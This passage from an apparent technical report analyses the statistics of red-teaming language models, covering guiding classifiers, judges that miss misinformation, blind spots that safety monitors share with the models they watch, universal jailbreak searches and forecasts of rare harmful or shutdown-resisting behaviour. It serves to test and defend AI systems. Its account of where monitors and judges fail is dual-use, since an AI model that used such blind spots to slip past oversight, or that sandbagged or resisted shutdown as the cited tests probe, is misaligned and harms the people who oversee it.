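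A learner can ensure one-sided error only if its labels are correct. Suppose the failing inputs on a line from 0 to 1 lie between 0.40 and 0.42, and the tester has found failures at 0.405 and 0.415. If the learner flags only the stretch between known failures, it cannot produce a false positive. But if the judge mislabels a pass at 0.90 as a failure, the flagged stretch grows from 1% of the line to almost 50%, and nearly all of it is harmless. If the data also include a pass between 0.415 and 0.90, no interval fits the labels and the guarantee no longer applies.

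The opposite mistake, labeling a real failure as a pass, breaks the guarantee of Hashimoto and colleagues. Their search rejects an input only if every classifier that fits the data rejects it. When the judge mislabels a failure this way, all of those classifiers reject it, and they may reject similar failures too.

The judges' misses also clustered by subject. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on one model, and 14 of those 16 involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Misinformation also accounted for 23 of the 35 misses by the moderation tool, which has no category for it. A guiding classifier trained on such verdicts would learn to treat requests for misinformation as safe, and a tester who measured its recall with the same judge would not notice the error.

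Some of this disagreement is about what harm means. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. They recommend stating the criterion and checking the judge against a small labelled sample. When failures are rare, such a sample helps with false alarms but not with missed failures. People can recheck every reported failure, but the failures that the judge misses are hidden among perhaps a million passes.

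### Few examples of unfamiliar failures

Ordinary training is designed to minimise the total number of mistakes, not to make them independent. A kind of failure with 50 examples among 1,000 therefore has little effect on training, and a kind with no examples has none.

Training on examples of a risk can help a safety classifier catch much more of it. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 52.5% of harmful inputs in a test of risks from AI agents, and 94.1% after the researchers trained an extra component on examples of those risks. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because the original classifier was very conservative (95% of its flags were correct) and would have caught more with a looser threshold.

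Other evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the classifier with the highest accuracy on public prompts fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on newly written ones, while the smallest drop among the classifiers was 6.5 percentage points. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the harm categories from the list given to various models and found that most struggled to tell when a harm lay outside the list, though a model can fail that test and still recognise that the content is unsafe. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar harms more directly, by leaving risk topics out of its training. On three of the four topics, the classifier did about as well as when it had trained on them.

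A classifier can catch or miss unfamiliar failures, and a tester can't assume either outcome. One precaution is to assign a higher risk to unfamiliar inputs, as the humanoid predictor built by Uesato and colleagues does for starting conditions unlike any in its training data. This enlarges the flagged region, and it helps only if the new failures arise from inputs that the predictor identifies as unusual.

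### Blind spots that the classifier shares

When a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, most of its remaining failures will be on requests it doesn't recognise as harmful. If the guiding classifier relies on the same cues, it will miss those requests too. Suppose the model and the classifier each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the classifier flags 99% of the requests on which the model fails. If the classifier also misses half of the requests the model misses, its recall on failures drops to 50%, even though it still catches 99% of harmful requests overall.

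*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the closest measurement of this effect. Karne tested seven safety classifiers on 647 harmful requests, with each set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. In the part of the test where the model answered most often, the classifiers caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes the gap largely to the model and the classifiers treating the same feature of a request as a sign of harm. The most direct evidence for this explanation is an intervention on one classifier.

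Combining classifiers did not solve the problem. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two classifiers missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. Of 344 requests that got past the model's refusals, the best single classifier missed 153. All seven together missed 184 when their combined false-alarm rate was held at 1%, because each classifier then needed a stricter threshold.

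Panels of language models that act as judges have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

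k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an error correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The task is unrelated to harm, and the 100 people often disagreed with each other, so the exact figures may not apply to red-teaming.

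Choosing a different kind of judge seems to help only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges picking the better of two answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Their errors remained correlated across model families, prompt styles and training seeds (the random numbers that start a training run).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This measures whether models make the same mistake, not how often they are wrong on the same questions. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the pattern extends to harm, an independent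 guide will be harder to find as models improve.

Models' forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong.

These studies make shared blind spots likely, but none of them compares a guiding classifier's recall with the failures that random testing finds.

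### What repair leaves behind

Red-teaming usually leads to repairs, which remove the failures that the classifier can find. Suppose its recall is r, and developers fix a share c of the failures inside the flagged region but none outside it. Recall on the remaining failures is then

r(1 − c) / (1 − cr).

If recall r is 0.9 and developers fix 90% of the flagged failures, recall falls to 0.47. If they fix 99%, it falls to 0.08. The model is safer in both cases, but the same classifier now misses most of the remaining failures.

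The formula assumes that fixing one failure does not fix others. A model that learns to refuse one dangerous request may also refuse others that the classifier would have missed, which would slow the fall in recall. Developers can also retrain the classifier, but they need examples of the failures it missed.

The closest measurements come from replaying old failures. When Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents this way, they needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing, so most agents had not fully overcome their old weaknesses. One agent had overcome them but still failed elsewhere. Similarly, GPT-5.4 passed OpenAI's old prompts about non-violent crime but failed elsewhere.

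*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor updates in rounds. The inputs that most often get past it either use new attack techniques or are ordinarily worded but concern kinds of harm it was never trained on. This fits the argument about repair, but an unrepaired classifier could have the same weaknesses. To find new kinds of harm, the system collects conversations whose meaning is unusually far from the training data and groups similar ones. People then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise.

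None of these studies measured a guiding classifier's lift before and after a repair, so the claim that repeated repair reduces the lift to one is an argument rather than a measured result.

### Two families of failures

A high measured lift can hide a family of failures that the classifier does nothing to find. Suppose the flagged region covers 1% of inputs. A familiar family makes up 95% of the failure rate, and the classifier's recall on it is 0.99. An unfamiliar family makes up the other 5%, with a recall of 0.01. Overall recall is

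0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941,

and dividing by 0.01 gives a lift of about 94. The lift is 99 for the familiar family but only 1 for the unfamiliar one. Guided queries find unfamiliar failures no more often than random queries do.

The classifier is wrong on 99% of unfamiliar failures, but its overall error rates don't reveal this. It is wrong on about 1% of all inputs and 5.9% of all failures, which looks like a mild departure from independence. The problem is also hard to see in the search results, because only about one in 1,900 of the failures the classifier finds is unfamiliar, compared with one in 20 of those that random testing finds.

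If developers remove 90% of the familiar family of failures, evenly across flagged and unflagged inputs, the lift falls from 94 to 65. If they remove 99%, it falls to 17. If they remove the whole family, the failure rate falls to a twentieth of what it was. Only unfamiliar failures then remain, and the lift is 1, meaning the classifier is no better than chance at finding them.

The result is slightly worse if the repair removes only the flagged failures of the familiar family, because the 1% of the family that the classifier missed remains. The lift on all remaining failures is then 0.84, so guided queries find failures less often than random ones.

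### When tilted sampling helps

A search can make each input more likely the higher it scores, without a sharp boundary around a flagged region. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search that multiplies each scenario's probability by e^(βS), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. S is a predicted score, higher for scenarios that look more like failures, and β sets how strongly the search favours high scores.

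They prove that, for a given β, tilting makes failures more common if and only if

E[e^(βS) | failure] > E[e^(βS) | no failure].

The average of e^(βS) must be higher among failures than among non-failures. For positive β, this holds if failures are more likely than non-failures to score above any given cutoff. The score need not be an accurate probability or separate the two groups completely.

If every failure outscores every non-failure by at least m, the share of failures in the tilted sample is at least

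1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−βm)).

For a failure rate of one in a million, half of the sample consists of failures once βm reaches about 13.8.

A guiding classifier is the special case where S is 1 inside the flagged region and 0 outside it. The condition then requires the classifier to flag a larger share of failures than of passes, that is, to have a lift above one. In the two-family example, it flags 94% of failures and about 1% of passes, so tilting helps overall. For the unfamiliar family, both shares are 1%, so no value of β makes its failures more common.

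A few extreme scores can satisfy the condition even if most failures score low. Suppose 1% of failures score 10, the other 99% score 0, and every pass scores 1. At β = 1, tilting makes failures about 81 times more common overall, but makes those that score 0 about 2.7 times rarer. At β = 0.1, failures become slightly rarer overall. A tester therefore has to check the condition at the β the search will use, and separately for each kind of failure that matters.

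The condition also refers to a learned model of scenarios, which may differ from reality. Khandait and colleagues warn that stronger tilting can magnify the model's errors in high-scoring regions. Their search runs each chosen scenario in the real simulator, so the failures it finds are genuine, but some may come from scenarios that would rarely occur. They tested the method on simulated vehicles and control systems, where it matched or outperformed existing methods. They did not test it on language models.

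### Guidance without independence

Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the speedup in the 2014 theorem. Yu and Qian's proof uses a recall of 1 − ε, where ε is the classifier's overall error rate. If none of the classifier's errors fall in the target, recall is 1 and the search does better than the bound.

An accurate classifier has little recall left to gain. With a 1% error, recall can rise at most from 99% to 100%. A smaller flagged region can increase the lift more. Suppose the good region covers 1% of inputs, the target is a tiny part of it, and the classifier's error is 0.5%. The bound guarantees a lift of about 66, allowing for every error to be a false positive. If the errors are instead all misses in the good region outside the target, the classifier flags only 0.5% of inputs and still finds the whole target, so its lift is 200.

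Unfavourable errors can be far more harmful, since they can reduce the lift to zero. But a classifier can badly violate independence and still be useful, like the one in the first section, which missed half of all failures but had a lift of 50. Any lift above one saves queries, provided the tester knows it applies to the failures being sought.

The classifiers that Karne tested would qualify. Where the model answered most often, they caught 4–55% of the requests it answered while flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. If harmful requests in real use resembled those in the test, the lift would be between 4 and 55. Retraining can also reduce a blind spot after a tester finds it. Karne retrained one classifier on the kinds of request it had been missing and on harmless requests in the same styles, then reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. Its recall on answered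 requests that were not in the training data rose from 24% to 89%.

The lift is still hard to know. Leaving out one kind of failure at a time during training shows how well a classifier generalises, but only to kinds that the tester already knows. Uesato and colleagues had a stronger check because they could run 20 million random episodes to measure the humanoid agent's true failure rate. With 15,000 guided episodes, their estimate fell within a factor of three of that rate 95% of the time, which they take as evidence that the predictor covers all the failures. But at that tolerance, a predictor could still pass if it missed failures that make up half of the true rate. They report similar results at other tolerances, but missing a kind of failure that makes up 5% of the rate would shift the estimate by only 5%, which is less than the uncertainty in their brute-force figure.

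## What the bounds say about red-teaming budgets

A tester who knows the failure rate and the classifier's lift can calculate how many queries to plan for by adding the training queries, T, to the earlier formula for a mixed search. If a share λ of the queries is guided, finding at least one failure with probability 1 − δ takes

T + ln(1/δ) / (p[(1 − λ) + λ × lift]) queries,

The sum is cautious, because queries drawn at random for training can also find failures.

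In the two-family example, the classifier has a lift of 94 overall but only 1 on an unfamiliar family that makes up 5% of the failure rate. At p = one in a million, with half of the queries guided, finding a failure with 95% probability takes about 63,000 queries plus training. Random testing takes 3 million, so guidance saves queries as long as training uses fewer than about 2.9 million. Under the square-root trade-off, training and search together took tens of thousands of queries, but that result assumed independent errors.

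Any failure those 63,000 queries find will almost certainly be a familiar one. Unfamiliar failures occur once in 20 million inputs, and with a lift of 1 the tester needs about 60 million queries for a 95% chance of finding one. If the classifier's recall on them is zero, only the random half of the queries can find them, and the total rises to 120 million. A test of 1 million queries would hit familiar failures nearly 50 times on average and still have at least a 95% chance of finding no unfamiliar ones.

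Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### What an empty result proves

Suppose a tester runs 1 million queries, half drawn at random from the deployment distribution and half guided by the classifier, and finds no failures. By the 3/N rule, the 500,000 random queries show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 6 in a million. A product at that limit would fail about 6,000 times in a billion uses. The bound doesn't depend on the classifier, but it assumes that the judge is reliable and that the deployment distribution doesn't change.

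The guided queries bound the failure rate only within the flagged region. If that region covers 1% of inputs, 500,000 passes there show that fewer than 6 in a million flagged inputs fail, so flagged inputs can account for at most 60 failures in a billion uses. The guided queries never tested the other 99% of inputs, which could still produce almost all of the 6,000 failures.

To draw a conclusion about the whole distribution from the guided queries, the tester has to know the classifier's recall, which is the share of failures it flags. If recall is at least 10%, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 6 failures per million uses to 0.55. At 50% recall the bound is 0.12, and at 94% it is 0.063. The queries and results are the same in every case, so this nearly hundredfold improvement comes entirely from what the tester believes about recall.

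Measuring recall requires failures that the tester found without the classifier's help. If 59 randomly found failures all lie in the flagged region, recall is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of one in a million, finding 59 failures takes about 59 million random queries. Even showing that recall is at least 50% takes five random failures, all in the flagged region, or about 5 million queries. By then, random testing has already produced failures and a rough estimate of their rate.

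Developers measure recall on examples they already have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitors that block dangerous answers caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in an evaluation set. The set combined borderline cases from real use, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in real use. These monitors block answers rather than guide a search, but their measured recall also covers only known kinds of failure.

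A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence if the judge misses some. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 responses to attempted attacks and found that the judge missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that rate, 500,000 random queries provide only as much evidence as about 382,000 with a judge that misses nothing, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 6 to about 8 in a million. The share missed ranged from 11% for cybersecurity to 33% for biology, so a correction based on the average can be too small for the failure that matters most.

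### Forecasting beyond the test set

The 3/N rule treats all passes alike, although some prompts come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences between prompts to predict risks at a larger scale than they test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer shows the behaviour of interest (for harmful answers, the harm probability discussed earlier).

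The worst prompt in a larger set is usually more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues forecast by how much. They convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises with P. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. They then extend the line to predict more extreme scores, such as the one that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

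On this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 exceeds about 10^(−4.5), and one in 100,000 exceeds about 10^(−3.4), a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

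Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that looks straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow it and test the resulting forecasts.

The forecasts cover three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts above a given elicitation probability, and the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour. The last can be high even if every prompt has a low elicitation probability. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, running each prompt once gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

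For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to elicit harmful information. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model being tested. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

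These errors are large, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Predictions of how many prompts would exceed a threshold were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands.

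The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer covered up to 500,000 answers and were off by a factor of about 20 on average when the test set had 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend to billions of prompts, but generating enough prompts to check was too expensive.

In another experiment, on behaviour closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%. This method takes far more queries, since sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts uses 100,000. They suggest reducing that number with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed.

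The method also worked without adversarial users. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, Jones and colleagues varied a developer's standing instructions to the model. They predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no instruction in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

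### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive prompt writer

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget. A tester wants the prompt with the highest elicitation probability and can generate prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet is better but costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt in the experiment. For example, the same budget might buy 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

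The tester first tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, then extrapolates each model's trend to the number of prompts the budget allows. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were more dangerous and its results improved faster as the number of prompts grew, but the forecast correctly favoured Haiku because it could write ten times as many prompts within the budget.

Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the gain is small. Many of the wrong choices hardly mattered because the two models' best prompts were about equally dangerous. When the difference was more than two orders of magnitude, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Its tendency to overestimate also grew the further it extrapolated, which could favour the cheaper model because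 its forecast is extrapolated further.

The experiment also suggests a way to choose a guiding classifier. A tester can run a small batch with each candidate classifier and compare how quickly the worst results rise, rather than comparing only the averages.

### When the forecast is too low

The forecast tends to err high, which is safer than erring low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) have since revised as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, attributes this to how the method plots the highest scores. The highest of 1,000 scores is plotted as if about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed it. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true share is smaller by a factor of about 1.8. The error is largest for the top score, and this tilts the line upwards.

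The forecast is too high if scores in the tail rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

Like the forecasts from reworded prompts, this one can be far too low if the test set misses a rare, high-risk kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of 1 million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100.

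Forecasts can also be too low with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and predicted the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. Jones and colleagues may have underestimated less often because they generated the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, which makes a rare and very different kind of prompt less likely.

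Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training that only reduced the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, the fine-tuning reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for reward.

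On the toxic prompts, an early version of the training ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The method needs training prompts that include the rare kinds, so it can't protect against a kind of failure that is also missing from the large set.

### What testers actually spend

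The largest published efforts use more computing power than some of these examples would require, but they rarely sample at random. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, meaning attacks that work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. At one minute per query on one chip, that would be 42 million queries, which is 14 times the random-sampling budget for a one-in-a-million failure but fewer than the 60 million for the unfamiliar family. Because the searches targeted particular attacks, their results don't bound the failure rate in ordinary use.

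Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before release. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. Such feedback can show how close a failed attempt came, rather than only whether it worked, which may explain why a few hours of expert work succeeded after so much computation.

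FAR.AI built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500 combinations. It tried each attack on eight requests per subject and ran the full test only on the attacks that did well. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that this screening cuts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by a factor of about 5 to 11, depending on the model and subject. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expertise also increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold for some models, so an expert can guide the search as a classifier would.

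FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models in the final comparison, but describes this result as "not a certificate of safety". If 1,000 randomly chosen attack combinations all fail against a model, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work, by the 3/N rule. With hundreds of millions of valid combinations, that could be several hundred thousand working attacks.

Other evaluations are much smaller. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes refusal tests that use a set of thousands of harmful queries. The table shows what test sets of several sizes could prove if no test found a failure and each test counted as an independent random draw.

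| Test | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of attacks, FAR.AI | 1,000 | 1 in 330 combinations |
| Sessions in Anthropic's audit | 2,300 | 1 in 770 sessions |
| Random half of the million-query example | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 inputs |
| GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues | about 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 conversations |
| Random test for a one-in-a-million failure | 3 million | 1 in 1 million inputs |
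| Random test for the unfamiliar family | 60 million | 1 in 20 million inputs |

The bounds refer to different things, so they can't be ranked. A failure that occurs in one of 770 difficult audit sessions could be far rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's bound is also too optimistic because the sessions reuse scenarios and are therefore not independent.

### How much of the budget should be random

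The right share of random queries depends on whether the tester mainly wants to find a failure quickly or to learn about failures the classifier misses. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success when p is one in a million, not counting training.

| Random share | Any failure, with a lift of 94 | An unfamiliar failure that the classifier never flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million | 60 million |
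| 90% | 290,000 | 67 million |
| 50% | 63,000 | 120 million |
| 10% | 35,000 | 600 million |
| 0% | 32,000 | impossible |

When the lift is high, guiding a small share of queries brings most of the benefit. Guiding one query in ten makes the search about ten times faster and raises the number of queries needed to find an unflagged failure by only 11%. Going from half guided to 90% guided saves another 28,000 queries, but finding an unflagged failure then takes five times as many. A tester with good evidence of a high lift can therefore keep most queries random and still find familiar failures quickly.

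With a lift of 4, guiding one query in ten saves only 23% of the queries, and guiding half of them saves 60%. When the lift is unknown, an even split is a reasonable default because it needs at most twice as many queries as random testing alone, as in DeepMind's parallel search. To support a claim about the failure rate, the tester should first set the number of random queries using the 3/N rule and treat guided queries as extra. The random share should also rise after each round of repairs, unless new tests show that the classifier still finds the remaining failures.

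### Reusing old failures

Failures from earlier versions of a model are most valuable as training data for the classifier, because reusing labels from those versions brings T in the budget formula close to zero. As with DeepMind's agents, this works only if the new model fails in ways related to the earlier failures.

Old failures are also useful for checking repairs. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That result shows that the repair worked against this attack, but not that it would stop others, so testers also need to search for new attacks. For OpenAI's next major model, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes both tests against previously found jailbreaks and new rounds of automated red-teaming.

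### Reporting the result

A failure rate of zero means little without the number of tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests without a jailbreak. Any rate below 0.5% rounds to 0.00, so a test of 3,000 requests could have up to 14 failures and still produce this figure. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. To derive a bound from this, a reader needs to know how many responses the monitor checked and what share of such behaviour it would catch.

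The number of attempts per task also matters. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* lists an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be over 99%. Some tasks evidently resist repeated attacks much better than others, and a single average would not show this.

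A tester should therefore report random and guided queries separately, along with the source of the random inputs, the number of runs per input and the judge's estimated miss rate. For the million-query example, a useful report might read: "We found no failures in 500,000 conversations drawn at random from last month's use. Our judge catches about 76% of known failures, so we estimate with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 8 in a million. We also found no failures in 500,000 guided queries. If the classifier flags at least half of all failures, the bound falls to about 0.15 in a million, but we have tested the classifier's recall only on known kinds of failure."
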